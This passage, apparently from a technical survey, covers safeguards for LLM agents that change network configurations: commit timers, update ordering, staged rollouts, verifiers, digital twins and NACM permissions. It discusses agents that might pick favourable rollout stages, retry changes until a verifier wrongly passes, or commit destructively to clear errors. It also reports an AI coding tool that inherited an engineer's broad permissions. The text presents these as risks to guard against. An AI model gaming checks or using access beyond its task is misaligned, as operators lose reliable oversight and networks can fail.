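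This check covers only changes made through NSO. An engineer can still log in to a router and edit its configuration directly, which NSO can detect but not prevent. NSO's `sync-to` command overwrites the router's configuration with NSO's copy. The harness should not offer this command to an agent, because an agent that used it to clear an "out of sync" error could delete a firewall rule that an engineer had just added to stop an attack.

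NSO also lets operators define policies that must hold across the network. A rule that at least one of a site's two links stays enabled could stop an engineer and an agent from shutting down both. A change that violates a policy can produce either a warning or an error. In Cisco's example of a warning, the user types "yes" and the commit proceeds. An agent might well do the same, so policies that apply to agents should produce errors, which nobody can override.

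### When a device is unreachable

By default, NSO rejects a whole transaction if any device in it is down. That is reasonable for three switches but awkward for a large network. If 1,000 devices are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, the probability that all are available at a given moment is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

NSO therefore offers a commit queue, which stores the edits for each device and sends them when it can. In Cisco's demonstration, one of three routers is switched off. NSO prints "Commit complete" and then raises an alarm because it can't connect to that router. An agent that read only the first message would report the job as done. The harness can request the queue's synchronous mode, which waits for a result. It should also tell the agent which devices are still pending.

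If a router comes back online and rejects a queued change, NSO's copy of the router's configuration won't match the router until somebody fixes the problem. In the queue's atomic mode, NSO can also reject the change on the other devices, but only if it can reach them.

No controller can guarantee that an unreachable device will match the others by a given time. If contact failed during a commit, the controller can't determine which configuration the device is running. The controller can wait to start until every device is reachable, and a confirmed commit limits how long an unconfirmed change lasts. Even with both safeguards, the devices can still end up with different configurations once the change has been confirmed on the first one.

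### Faults that exist only during the update

Even if every device accepts a change, they do not all switch over at the same instant. Suppose routers A and B each have a link to network D, and engineers set their routes to D by hand. A currently sends its traffic for D through B. The operator wants to take B's link out of service, so B must send its traffic for D through A, and A must use its own link.

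| Routers changed | A sends traffic for D to | B sends traffic for D to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | B | D | Traffic arrives |
| Only B | B | A | Traffic loops between A and B |
| Only A | D | D | Traffic arrives |
| Both | D | A | Traffic arrives |

The loop occurs only if B changes before A, and it ends when A changes, so a test of the finished network would not find it. While it lasts, it could crowd out other traffic on the link between A and B. Each packet carries a counter that every router lowers by one, and a router drops the packet when the counter reaches zero. A packet that starts with 64 could cross the link about 60 times, or 30 times in each direction, so 10 Mbit/s of traffic for D would become about 300 Mbit/s each way.

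To avoid the loop, the harness should change a router only after the next router on its new path has changed. A packet that reaches a changed router then passes through only changed routers until it reaches its destination. A packet at an unchanged router follows the old path until it reaches its destination or a changed router. If the old and new paths are each free of loops, changing the routers in this order cannot create one.

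The rule applies to one destination at a time. If two destinations require opposite orders, the harness has to split the change. The harness also has less control when routers calculate their own paths with a protocol such as OSPF, because a single edit can make many routers update their routes at slightly different times.

Confirmed commits can revert changes in the wrong order. Suppose the harness commits on A at 0 seconds and on B at 20, both with a 300-second timeout, and then loses contact. If the changes carry tokens, A reverts at 300 seconds and B at 320. For those 20 seconds, A and B send traffic back and forth, which is the loop the harness had avoided by committing on A first. To prevent this, B has to revert before A. With a 240-second timeout, B would revert at 260 seconds, 40 seconds before A.

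Making changes in a good order can also remove the need for an all-or-nothing change. In the camera example, the harness could first allow VLAN 120 on the links between the switches, then connect the recorder to both VLANs, move the cameras one switch at a time, and finally remove the recorder from VLAN 20. If the harness lost contact halfway, every camera could still reach the recorder. This approach needs more steps and a recorder that supports two VLANs, but it suits agents, which sometimes run out of turns partway through a task.

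### Starting with a few devices

Some faults in a correct-looking change appear only under real traffic. A staged rollout limits the damage by applying the change to a few devices, measuring the effect, and then extending it to more devices or stopping. The old and new configurations have to work side by side during the rollout, so the three camera switches in the original VLAN change could not be changed in separate stages. An operator with 200 such sites could instead change all three switches at one site first, then those at five more.

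The first stage has to be varied as well as small. Suppose a change fails only on one router model, which makes up 2% of a large network. Ten routers chosen at random would include at least one of that model with a probability of

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

or 18%. With 100 routers the figure is about 87%, but then more customers are exposed. Choosing one router of each model and role for the first stage finds such a fault with fewer devices.

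An agent should not choose the stages or judge whether to continue, for the same reason it should not confirm its own commit. It might pick the devices where its change is most likely to work. The harness must store a reverse change for each completed stage, because the timers on the first devices will have stopped long before the last stage begins.

### Cloudflare's outages in 2025

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, had two large outages within three weeks because configuration changes reached its whole network at once. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate rows. The query generated a file of traits that a machine learning model used to recognise automated traffic. The duplicates more than doubled the file's size and pushed it past a limit of 200 traits, which crashed the software that read it.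 Failures began at about 11:20 UTC, and most traffic did not recover until 14:30 (Cloudflare, 2025).

Cloudflare had been making the database change gradually, but this did not protect the network from a file that depended on the database. A new version of the file went to every machine every five minutes, and it was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it. The network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers at first suspected an attack.

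Before the outage of 5 December, Cloudflare's engineers were enlarging a memory buffer to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability, and they were correctly rolling out this change in stages. An internal testing tool did not support the new size, so they turned the tool off through a separate system that reaches every server within seconds. According to Cloudflare (2025), turning it off exposed a bug that had existed for years, and sites that accounted for about 28% of the company's HTTP traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes.

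The second change looked harmless because the tool had no effect on customer traffic. An agent could make the same judgement, so the harness should send every change through the staged path unless a person approves an exception. Speed does help in an emergency, as the same system spread the correction to the whole network in about a minute.

Cloudflare's accounts of the two changes do not mention a language model agent. The November file came from ordinary automation, and the accounts attribute the December change to Cloudflare's own team.

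### How far Cloudflare had got by 2026

In December 2025, Cloudflare (2025) announced a plan called "Code Orange: Fail Small", whose main aim was to release configuration the same way as software. Cloudflare's software updates go to employees first, then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on free plans. Each team defines in advance which measurements indicate failure, and a failed stage triggers an automatic rollback.

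The work itself caused an outage on 20 February 2026, an irony that *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2026) also points out. Engineers had automated the risky manual task of removing address ranges that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to announce. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains that the new program sent a request with an empty value. The server returned every customer-owned range instead of only those awaiting deletion, and the program began deleting them all.

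The program withdrew the ranges one after another, and had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 after 50 minutes, when an engineer stopped it. At that rate it would have withdrawn the rest in another two and a half hours. The slow pace protected most customers, but this was not a staged rollout, because no automatic check measured the effect and stopped the program. The system for quickly restoring an earlier state was not yet in use, and full recovery took until 23:03 UTC, just over five hours after the first withdrawals. Again, the account mentions no language model agent.

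In spring 2026, Cloudflare declared the plan complete. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* describes a new system, Snapstone, which packages configuration changes, releases them gradually and reverses them if measurements get worse. The company claims that the completed work would have prevented both 2025 outages. The original plan covered any configuration change sent to the network, but in the announcement Cloudflare promises gradual release only "in most cases" and does not list the exceptions. It also updates groups of customers separately on some systems and is still extending this practice to others. None of the company's claims has been independently tested.

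Tuber and Trumic also propose a circuit breaker, a check that stops changes when they happen too fast or affect too much of the network. An agent's harness needs one even if each of its tools can change only one device. An agent could call a VLAN tool 500 times, and every call would look like a small change to one switch. The harness has to count changes across calls and agents, and pause all changes when the total passes a limit.

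## Checking what a change will do to the network before it is committed

Timers and circuit breakers act only after a change has gone live. Software can also look for faults beforehand, using methods that range from reading a single line of configuration to running a copy of the network.

### Five levels of checking

| Level | Catches | Lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | A routing command entered in the wrong mode | A rule that refers to an access list that does not exist |
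| YANG constraints | The missing access list | Different MTUs at the two ends of a link |
| Written policy | The different MTUs | A new link cost that sends traffic around a firewall |
| Computed routing and forwarding | The detour around the firewall | A command that the vendor's software handles differently from the checker's model |
| Emulation | The vendor's unexpected behaviour | A switch chip with too little memory for the new routes |

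The device usually covers the top two levels when it validates a candidate. A written policy is a set of rules about what configurations may contain, and these can compare several devices. *Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose checks include whether the MTUs on the network's links agree, which would find the mismatch in the earlier OSPF example.

A program can compute forwarding by reading the configurations of all the devices and working out where each packet would go. Emulation, which NetConfArena uses, runs the vendors' own router software. Auge and colleagues describe a trade-off between realism and scale. A computed model can cover a large network but doesn't account for how much traffic there is. Emulation reproduces the quirks of each vendor's software but needs much more computing power and time. A physical replica is more realistic still but can cover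 only a small part of the network. Simulators fall in between and can predict whether a link will be overloaded.

In the RIP example, a computed forwarding check would have shown before the commit that Aria would lose its route, provided the checker modelled RIP's offset lists.

### How a verifier predicts where traffic will go

A network verifier is a program that computes how a network would forward packets and tests the result against stated properties. Batfish, a widely used open-source example, sends no packets and needs no access to the live network.

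Suppose router A can reach a server network, S, by two paths. One goes through F, a firewall, and then C. The other goes through B and then C. OSPF gives each link a cost and chooses the path with the lowest total. An agent has to move traffic off the link from A to F before maintenance, so it raises that link's cost from 10 to 100:

| Path from A to S | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|
| Through F and C | 10 + 10 = 20 | 100 + 10 = 110 |
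| Through B and C | 15 + 15 = 30 | 15 + 15 = 30 |

The operator's invariant is that all traffic from A to S passes through F. A check with Batfish would go like this:

1. The harness collects the configurations of all four routers and substitutes A's candidate for its running configuration.
2. Batfish translates the vendors' formats into one common model.
3. It works out which routers would exchange routes, for example by checking that the addresses at both ends of a link belong together.
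4. It calculates the routes that each router would learn and choose, and repeats the calculation until no routing table changes.
5. From these tables, software draws a forwarding graph for S, which shows the next router at every step. The graph now runs from A to B to C.
6. The software tests the invariant on the graph. A path from A to S exists, but it does not pass through F, so the change fails.

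A ping from A to a server in S would still have succeeded. The firewall would have stopped inspecting the traffic without any visible outage.

Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, use Batfish for the forwarding calculation and a second tool, Config2Spec, to extract properties from the graphs. Their properties take four forms:

- Reachability: traffic from a given router can reach a given network.
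- Isolation: traffic from the router cannot reach the network.
- Waypointing: traffic between them always passes through a named third router.
- Load balancing: traffic between them is spread over a given number of paths.

### Repairing broken networks in CORNETTO

Protogeros and colleagues at ETH Zurich built a benchmark called CORNETTO on this method. Each scenario starts with a working configuration for a whole network. Software then introduces one or more of 27 types of fault, such as an extreme OSPF cost, a wrong subnet mask or a missing BGP filter. The model receives the topology, the damaged configurations and a list of the properties that no longer hold, and has to find and repair the faults.

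The benchmark contains each fault type alone and 50 combinations of two to eight faults, chosen so that every feasible pair of types occurs together at least once. Each of the 77 fault sets appears in a small, a medium and a large network, which makes 231 scenarios. The networks have 20 to 754 nodes and use real topologies, but software generated the configurations because operators rarely publish theirs.

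A network has about 16,100 lines of configuration on average. The faults change an average of 0.44% of those lines and break 6.8% of the network's properties, though in the worst case they break almost half. The size of a diff is therefore a poor guide to the damage it can do.

Protogeros and colleagues gave nine models one prompt per scenario, and allowed a second attempt only if software could not read the answer. GPT-5.2 did best, fully repairing 25.5% of the networks without breaking anything else, and Claude 4.5 Opus repaired 24.3%. Newer models would probably do better, but they may still make similar kinds of error. When a network had several faults, the models often found some and stopped. Scores also fell as networks grew. However, a correctly configured router can provide evidence that its neighbour is misconfigured, and the strongest models did better with all the configurations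 than with only the faulty ones.

### Fix score and regression rate

A repair can restore some properties and break others, so Protogeros and colleagues use two scores. Let F be the number of broken properties the repair fixed, U the number it left unfixed, and R the number of regressions, meaning properties that held before the repair and fail after it.

Fix score = F / (F + U + R)

Regression rate = R / (F + U + R)

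Suppose a fault breaks 40 properties. One agent fixes 30, leaves 10 and breaks 10 others. Its fix score is 60% (30/50) and its regression rate is 20% (10/50). A more cautious agent fixes 24, leaves 16 and breaks nothing. Its fix score is also 60% (24/40), but its regression rate is zero. Most operators would prefer the second agent, since the first disrupted people whose connections were working.

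The scores are averages over many scenarios, so they do not show how the damage is distributed. A regression rate of 1.3% over 231 scenarios could mean slight damage in many networks, or a rate of 50% for each of six repairs and no damage from the rest.

The formula also works only for repairs. If an agent adds a VLAN to a healthy network, there are no broken properties to fix, so F and U are both zero. The rate is then 100% whether the change causes one regression or a thousand. For planned changes, a harness should instead count the regressions and normally reject any change that causes one.

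### What agents gained from tools

In a second study from the same group, *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) let four models work in steps on all 231 scenarios, with up to 30 tool calls each. An agent could list routers, read a configuration, look up the topology or the broken properties, edit a working copy, undo its edits and submit.

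The agents' fix scores were on average 12% higher than those from a single prompt, and their regression rates were 17% lower, apparently in percentage points. Asadli and colleagues attribute these gains partly to repeated verification in their abstract, but they had switched off verifier feedback in the runs that produced them. The gains must therefore have come from the other tools, such as those for reading files on demand and editing step by step.

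The verifier was then tested separately on two models. The `verify` tool reported which properties the agent had fixed, which were still broken and which it had newly broken.

| Model and setting | Fix score | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, no verifier | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, with verifier | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, with verifier and the whole problem in the prompt | 49.1% | 1.3% |
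| Qwen3.5-9B, no verifier | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with verifier | 20.0% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with verifier and the whole problem in the prompt | 14.8% | 8.3% |

The verifier reduced regressions for both models, but GPT-5 mini also fixed less. Asadli and colleagues suggest that the extra checks made it edit more conservatively.

This trade-off may be avoidable. When GPT-5 mini had the whole problem in its prompt, it reached its highest fix score and kept the low regression rate. The agent with the verifier may have read too little of the network. It cost $0.049 per task on average, against $0.091 without the verifier, and Asadli and colleagues attribute the higher cost to the large amount of text the reading tools return.

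Chance may also account for part of the drop. With the verifier on, GPT-5 mini scored 42.7% with a limit of 20 tool calls and 40.8% with a limit of 30, and Asadli and colleagues attribute this difference partly to randomness. The drop of 4.4 points is only about twice as large as that difference, and Qwen's gain of 1.4 points is smaller than it. The reduction in regressions is better supported, because it appears in both models and GPT-5 mini's regression rate stayed at or below 2.0% with limits of 10, 20 and 30 calls.

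For an operator, the verifier is probably worth having even if it lowers the fix score by a few points. Engineers are likely to be looking for an existing fault that the agent fails to repair, but nobody is looking for a new fault that the agent introduces.

### Specifications that operators do not have

The `verify` tool in this study gave the agents an advantage that few operators could provide, because it tested the same complete list of properties that Asadli and colleagues used for scoring. The list came from the undamaged configuration and averaged about 12,700 properties per network.

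An operator may have written down only a few hundred. Suppose the list contains 200 of the 12,700, and a faulty change breaks ten properties at random. The probability that at least one of the ten is on the list is

1 − (1 − 200/12,700)¹⁰ ≈ 0.15

or 15%. If the change breaks 100 properties, the figure is about 80%. Real faults do not break properties at random, and operators tend to write down the ones that matter most, so these numbers are only a rough guide. They do suggest that a short list is much better at detecting widespread damage than at protecting one small customer.

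One way to get the properties to check is to extract them from the configuration the network is running now, as CORNETTO does with its undamaged configurations. The check then rejects any change that breaks a property that holds today. But the current configuration may contain mistakes, such as a forgotten rule that lets visitors reach the payroll server, and the check would reject a change that fixes them. It would also reject some changes that operators want. If an operator asks for a connection to a new branch office, for example, the properties that isolate the branch have to fail.

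Auge and colleagues deal with this by comparing the network before and after the change and checking that only the expected differences appear. In the firewall example, the comparison would show that traffic from A now goes through B and no longer through F. The operator asked to move traffic off the link between A and F, so the new path is expected, but the loss of inspection is not. The list of expected differences should come from the operator's request, as should the tests during a confirmed commit.

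Language models can help to write the missing specifications. *MeshAgent* (Zhou, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) extracts invariants from sample queries and uses them to constrain what the model generates and to check the result. It reports that this consistently improved accuracy in three network management applications. *Program Details*, the programme of the SIGCOMM networking conference held in August 2026, describes Elastispec, a system that turns vendors' written advice on firewalls into formal rules, compares a company's firewalls with them, and reports possible gaps for a person to confirm. A model can misread a document as easily as a request, so somebody should review these rules before they become invariants. Each approved rule can then be reused to check thousands of changes.

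### When the verifier's model is wrong

CORNETTO uses Batfish both to define correct behaviour and to check the repair, so the benchmark cannot detect cases where Batfish's predictions differ from how a real router would behave. Protogeros and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers support a limited range of protocols and sometimes model complex behaviour inaccurately, which has held back their use.

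A modelling error can make a verifier reject a sound change or accept a faulty one. Wrongly accepted changes are a bigger problem with agents, because an agent can try many versions until one passes. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 2% of faulty changes. If an agent tries five different faulty versions, and the verifier's errors on them are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

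1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096

or nearly 10%. The agent does not need to be looking for a weakness, since it stops at the first version that passes. A harness can reduce the risk by limiting the number of attempts and sending the change to an engineer when the limit is reached.

A verifier also needs current configurations and some assumption about the routes that neighbouring networks will announce. The verifier may skip a line it does not recognise and compute the forwarding as if the line were absent. If the diff contains such a line, the harness should treat the check as failed.

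Some changes are also safe only while every link works. If an agent removes a site's backup route, all traffic still arrives until the main link fails. CORNETTO would not penalise this, because it tests each network in a single state. Testing the failure of each link in a 100-link network takes 100 further calculations, and testing each pair of failures takes another 4,950. Some verifiers can instead prove that a property holds under all possible failures. Protogeros and colleagues leave this harder test for later work.

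Analysing configurations will not find bugs in a router's software. GhostBuster, another system in the SIGCOMM programme, monitors running routers and checks whether the BGP messages they send could follow from the ones they received. In simulations it detected over 60% of bugs with no false positives, and it found previously unknown bugs in production routers. It works only once the faulty software is running, so it belongs with the live tests during a confirmed commit.

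### A tool to call or a gate to pass

Asadli and colleagues told their agents to always verify before submitting. The agents called the verifier two or three times per task on average, but nothing forced them to call it after their last edit or to act on the result. If an agent ran out of tool calls, the harness submitted whatever was in the working copy.

This explains how regressions could remain. The verifier tested the same properties as the scoring, so it could have detected every regression in the final results. A gate that rejected any submission with a regression would have reduced the regression rate to zero in this benchmark. Unless the harness could go back to an earlier version that had passed, some runs would have ended without a repair, and the fix score would probably have fallen.

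The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) contrasts two existing verifiers. Batfish is a tool for exploring what a change would do before deployment, while VeriFlow sits between a controller and the devices and blocks unsafe forwarding rules before they arrive.

An agent benefits from both. It can call the verifier while it works, and the harness can run the verifier again when the agent calls `commit_change`. For the second run to work as a gate, the harness has to follow a few rules:

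- It verifies the same stored change that `commit_change` will apply.
- It treats a crash or a timeout of the verifier as a failure.
- It keeps the invariants and the list of expected differences where the agent cannot edit them.
- It repeats the check if any device that the verifier read has changed since.

The last rule covers the earlier example of the site with two links, where an engineer and an agent each shut one. Each change would pass on its own, but together they would cause an outage. To prevent this, the harness could queue verified commits and test each one against the result of the one before, though this delays unrelated work.

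The harness could also keep some invariants out of the agent's tool and test them only at the gate, so that the agent cannot keep adjusting its change until those tests pass. If one of these tests fails, the result should go to an engineer, because repeated detailed refusals would reveal the hidden tests to the agent.

The wording of the verifier's failure report also matters, because "Waypointing failed" gives an engineer or an agent little help in finding the responsible line. SpecLens, a system also in the SIGCOMM programme, explains how individual settings preserve a property. In a study with 15 professional operators and 8 students, such explanations raised accuracy by 52% and reduced the time taken by 23%. Computing the explanations took 10 minutes for the configuration of Internet2, a real research network. That is acceptable before a planned change but slow for an agent that checks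 after every edit.

### Digital twins

A network digital twin is a virtual copy of a network that software keeps up to date with data from the real one. The term covers several kinds of checking, and what a particular twin can check depends on what it contains. Researchers at Cisco and the Swiss operator Swisscom developed Aether, which combines Batfish with a simulator and a machine learning model that predict performance under a given traffic load. They plan to add emulation, but the version they describe lacks it and would therefore miss some quirks of real router software.

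Aether stores the network as a graph of devices, settings and connections, and agents can query it without loading thousands of configuration lines. Five agents based on GPT-4o share the work:

- An assistant talks to the user and passes tasks to the other agents.
- A query agent looks up facts in the graph.
- An impact agent works out which devices and services the change may affect.
- A planning agent writes tests for this particular change.
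- A testing agent runs them against a copy of the network that includes the change.

None of these agents writes the configuration. A person or separate software does that, and a person approves the result.

Auge and colleagues tested Aether on prepared changes and on past incidents from a large internet provider. They report that it detected 100% of the errors, covered 92% to 96% of what its diagnosis should include, and took six to seven minutes. These results are promising, but they come from the system's own developers, who used human experts and generative AI to assess it. The past incidents were also faults that people already understood. For a new kind of change, the model's test plan may omit the test needed to catch an error. An operator should therefore check a fixed set of invariants on every change and use the agent's tests as a supplement.

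A check that takes six or seven minutes would be too long for many commit timers, but it causes no outage if it runs before the commit. The real network can change during that time, so the harness still has to confirm that the twin's data is current.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a similar arrangement in *Network Digital Twin and Agentic AI based Architecture for AI-driven Network Operations*, an Internet-Draft whose authors include staff of Huawei and three large operators. One agent generates a configuration, another validates it with the twin, an operator approves the plan and a third agent distributes it. The twin offers its functions as MCP tools. If validation fails, the twin may return a suggested correction. The harness should send that correction through every check again, because a change that passes validation in the twin may no longer match the operator's request.

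The draft describes an architecture but does not evaluate it. Wu and colleagues call the twin a "risk-free environment", which is true of running the test but not of acting on its result. They warn that outdated data can lead an agent to give wrong advice, and that simulation adds delay to an already slow model. During an outage, an operator may reasonably prefer a quick check of the most important invariants to a full simulation.

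### Use at Meta

Meta's *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wang, Lin et al., 2025) is one of the few published accounts of using language model agents to manage a very large network. It describes Confucius, a framework that had been in operation for two years and that supported more than 60 applications. Confucius divides a task into steps with set dependencies and connects the models to Meta's existing management tools. For critical operations, it uses the validation methods Meta already had and adds its own framework to prevent regressions.

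Confucius shows that a large operator found it practical to combine agents with established checks. But the number of applications is weak evidence of how safe their changes are, and some of them may never write to a device. A Meta engineer's account on @Scale (2026) describes agents that cut by 60% the time from detecting an incident to mitigating it. Those agents investigate faults after they occur, so the figure is not evidence about checks before a commit.

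No operator appears to have published how often pre-commit checks stopped its agents' faulty changes or rejected sound ones. An operator can estimate both rates before relying on the checks by running past changes through them, including changes that caused outages. For each outage the checks would have missed, an engineer can then work out whether an invariant was missing, the verifier's model was wrong, or no check of the configuration could have found the fault.

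## Permissions, approval and records

A change can pass every technical check and still be outside the agent's job. For example, an agent that assigns cameras to VLANs has no reason to edit routes. The device itself can reject such changes, even if the agent or its harness makes a mistake.

### How a device limits a writer

Bierman and Bjorklund (2018), in *Network Configuration Access Control Model*, define the IETF's standard permissions for NETCONF and RESTCONF, known as NACM. An administrator puts users into groups and writes an ordered list of rules for each group. A rule permits or denies certain kinds of access (create, read, update, delete or execute). It can apply to one place in the YANG tree, given as a path, and then also covers everything below it. When a user tries to write a setting, the device decides as follows:

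1. If an administrator has turned NACM off, or the session is a special recovery session, the device allows the write.
2. Otherwise, it finds the user's groups and reads their rules in order. The first rule that matches both the setting and the kind of access decides.
3. If no rule matches, the device refuses writes to any setting that the data model marks as sensitive.
4. For all other settings it applies the write default, which is to refuse.

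The other defaults are more permissive and let users read nearly everything and run most operations, including locks and commits. Only ending another user's session and deleting a whole configuration always need an explicit rule.

NACM checks permissions against the changes an edit would make. In the earlier MTU example, an agent deleted a port's address by leaving it out of a `replace` edit. If the agent's rules had let it update settings but not delete them, the device would have rejected the whole edit.

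At a commit, the device checks the user's rights only to the settings in the running configuration that would change. An agent with rights to a single setting can therefore commit a change to it. The same check prevents some accidental commits of other users' unfinished edits in a shared candidate. If an engineer has left a half-written firewall rule in the candidate, the device rejects a commit from an agent without rights to the firewall. It would accept a commit that includes another agent's unfinished port change if both agents may edit that port.

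This protection does not cover side effects, because a user needs no rights to settings that change as a consequence of a permitted edit. Some YANG models offer a choice between groups of settings, and filling in one group deletes the others. If a switch's model treated single-VLAN and multi-VLAN settings as such a choice, an agent with permission only to set a port's single VLAN could delete the port's list of VLANs. The harness can detect this by comparing every line of the diff with the agent's permissions.

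### A rule set for access ports

An access port is a switch port that serves one end device, such as a camera, in a single VLAN. The following rules let an agent choose the VLAN on two access ports of sw7, but keep it away from routing and user accounts (paths shortened, namespaces omitted):

```
<nacm>
  <groups>
    <group>
      <name>port-agents</name>
      <user-name>agent-ports-1</user-name>
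    </group>
  </groups>
  <rule-list>
    <name>port-agent-rules</name>
    <group>port-agents</group>
    <rule>
      <name>hide-accounts</name>
      <path>/system/aaa</path>
      <access-operations>*</access-operations>
      <action>deny</action>
    </rule>
    <rule>
      <name>port-3</name>
      <path>/interfaces/interface[name='Ethernet1/3']/ethernet/switched-vlan/config/access-vlan</path>
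      <access-operations>create update</access-operations>
      <action>permit</action>
    </rule>
    <rule>
      <name>port-4</name>
      <path>/interfaces/interface[name='Ethernet1/4']/ethernet/switched-vlan/config/access-vlan</path>
      <access-operations>create update</access-operations>
      <action>permit</action>
    </rule>
    <rule>
      <name>no-other-writes</name>
      <module-name>*</module-name>
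      <access-operations>create update delete</access-operations>
      <action>deny</action>
    </rule>
  </rule-list>
</nacm>
```

| The agent tries to | Result | Deciding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Move Ethernet1/3 to VLAN 120 | Allowed | `port-3` |
| Change the VLAN list on Ethernet1/1 | Refused | `no-other-writes` |
| Add a route | Refused | `no-other-writes` |
| Create a user account | Refused | `hide-accounts` |
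| Read the user accounts | The reply leaves them out | `hide-accounts` |
| Move Ethernet1/3 to VLAN 10, the management network | Allowed | `port-3` |

The last rule repeats the default, but it is worth having because it still matches first if somebody later changes the default or adds a permissive rule for all groups further down.

A path can match one port, or all ports if it omits the name. It cannot select "every port in access mode", so a switch with 46 access ports needs 46 rules, which a script can generate. It would be shorter to allow all ports with a single rule and put denials above it for the links to other switches, but the agent could then change the configuration of any new link between switches until someone remembered to add a denial.

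NACM omits data the agent is not allowed to read without returning an error, so the agent may wrongly conclude that the switch has no user accounts. The harness should tell the agent which parts of the configuration it cannot read. The verifier needs its own account with broader read access, because it might otherwise test an incomplete configuration.

A NACM recovery session bypasses every access rule so that an administrator can repair a faulty rule set. YumaWorks' *Access Control* describes the equivalent in one NETCONF server as a superuser account that operators should not use in normal operation. A harness should never have access to such an account. NACM covers only NETCONF and RESTCONF, so an agent with a command-line login needs equivalent limits on the command line.

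### Limits that paths cannot express

The table's last row shows a weakness. Moving a camera port into the management network could expose every switch to whoever unplugs the camera, but NACM allows it because a rule covers a setting and not the value written to it. NACM also keeps no count of earlier changes. The harness has to supply limits of this kind:

| Limit | What the harness checks before a commit |
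|---|---|
| At most five ports an hour | The ports in the diff, plus those changed in the last 60 minutes |
| Only VLANs 120 to 129 | The new value on each line of the diff |
| Only between 01:00 and 04:00 | The time |
| Only unused ports | Whether anything is connected to the port |
| Every change starts with a timer | The `confirmed` flag in its own commit request |

The timer is on the list because a NACM rule can permit or deny `commit` as a whole but cannot require a confirmed commit.

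For the hourly limit, the harness keeps a list of changed ports with the time of each change. Suppose an agent changes two ports at 10:05 and two more at 10:20, then proposes another two at 10:40. The total would be six, one over the limit, so the harness refuses and reports that the agent can try again after 11:05, when the first two drop out of the count. If the agent split the proposal, it could change only one of the two ports before then. The harness should take the ports from the diff, since a faulty tool might change more ports than its arguments name. It should also count changes that a timer later reversed, because they disturbed traffic too. If several agents share the limit, their changes need to go on the same list.

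### One identity for each agent

NACM identifies a writer only by the username of its session. If an MCP server logs in to every device with one account, that account needs the combined permissions of all the agents that use it, so the port agent could edit routes if another agent is allowed to. In their draft on human review, Cui and colleagues therefore register each agent as a separate user with its own permissions. An operator can then block one agent without stopping the others, and the device's log shows which agent made a change. The harness should hold the login details and keep them out of the model's context.

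An agent that uses an engineer's identity gets all of the engineer's permissions. In December 2025, there was an interruption to AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending. The Financial Times reported that the interruption followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, and that Kiro had inherited the permissions of the engineer using it and did not need a second approval. Amazon denied that AI was the cause and blamed misconfigured access controls.

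The two explanations are partly compatible, because access controls determine how much damage a bad decision can do, whoever makes it. Amazon is right that a person or a script with the same permissions could have caused the same interruption. But engineers often hold broad permissions on the assumption that they will rarely use most of them, and an agent may be less cautious. Although Cost Explorer is not a network device, a router would be just as exposed to an agent that logged in as a senior engineer.

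### Autonomy levels and the assurance contract

Permissions are one of the things an operator has to settle before giving an agent more freedom. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, by Bilal and four co-authors, defines an agent's level of autonomy by the tools it can read with, the tools it can write with and the gates it cannot bypass, regardless of how capable the model is.

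| Level | What the agent may do | What the operator must require |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Search, retrieve and summarise | Sources for every statement |
| Analyst | Also run diagnostic tools | Rules for when to stop and hand over to a person |
| Planner-executor | Also propose changes and carry out approved, safe ones | Policy and invariant checks, staged rollout, a rollback plan and a change record |
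| Closed loop | Read and act continuously within narrow limits | Automatic rollback, constant monitoring and regular audits |

An agent in NetConfArena fits none of these levels, because it can write to routers without passing any gate.

Bilal and colleagues turn each level into what they call an operational assurance contract. It has five parts, shown here with invented terms for the camera agent:

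- Tools: read sw7's configuration, propose a VLAN change and commit an approved one.
- Required evidence: the operator's request and the current settings of each affected port.
- Gates: NACM, the verifier, the hourly limit and human approval.
- Rollout, rollback and audit: a confirmed commit of 210 seconds, automatic reversal and a complete record.
- Budgets: 12 tool calls, ten minutes and a maximum risk of a harmful change.

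Whether an agent kept to the contract depends on the whole run. If it never read a port's current settings but happened to choose the right VLAN, the network would be fine, but the agent would still have broken the contract. This standard is stricter than NetConfArena's final-state tests.

The risk budget is the hardest part to use. It caps the probability that a committed change violates a policy or an invariant, and Bilal and colleagues insist that the estimate come from an independent test, not from the model. To support a cap of 1% with 95% confidence, an operator would need about 300 trial changes without a violation, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. The trials would also have to resemble the agent's real work. The contract is a proposed template, and nobody has yet shown that agents satisfying it cause fewer outages.

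The same survey measures how much evidence exists at each level. Its authors reviewed 185 publications and standards up to August 2026, of which 28 evaluated something based on a language model in network or IT operations. Only 13 of those were working systems:

| Level | Systems | Connected to production or tested on a real operational case |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1 | 1 |
| Analyst | 7 | 5, plus an early live prototype |
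| Planner-executor | 5 | 1 |
| Closed loop | 0 | 0 |

Four of the five planner-executors carried out limited actions, mostly in test environments. None of the 13 evaluations covered the full sequence of proposal, independent verification, execution and rollback, and none included an independent assessment of rollback. There is therefore the least evidence about situations in which an agent can do the most damage.

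Thirteen systems are too few for precise comparisons, and Bilal and colleagues did not have two people classify each publication independently. Companies may also run agents with write access that they have never described publicly, but these are little help to an operator deciding now whether to trust an agent.

### What a person needs in order to approve a change

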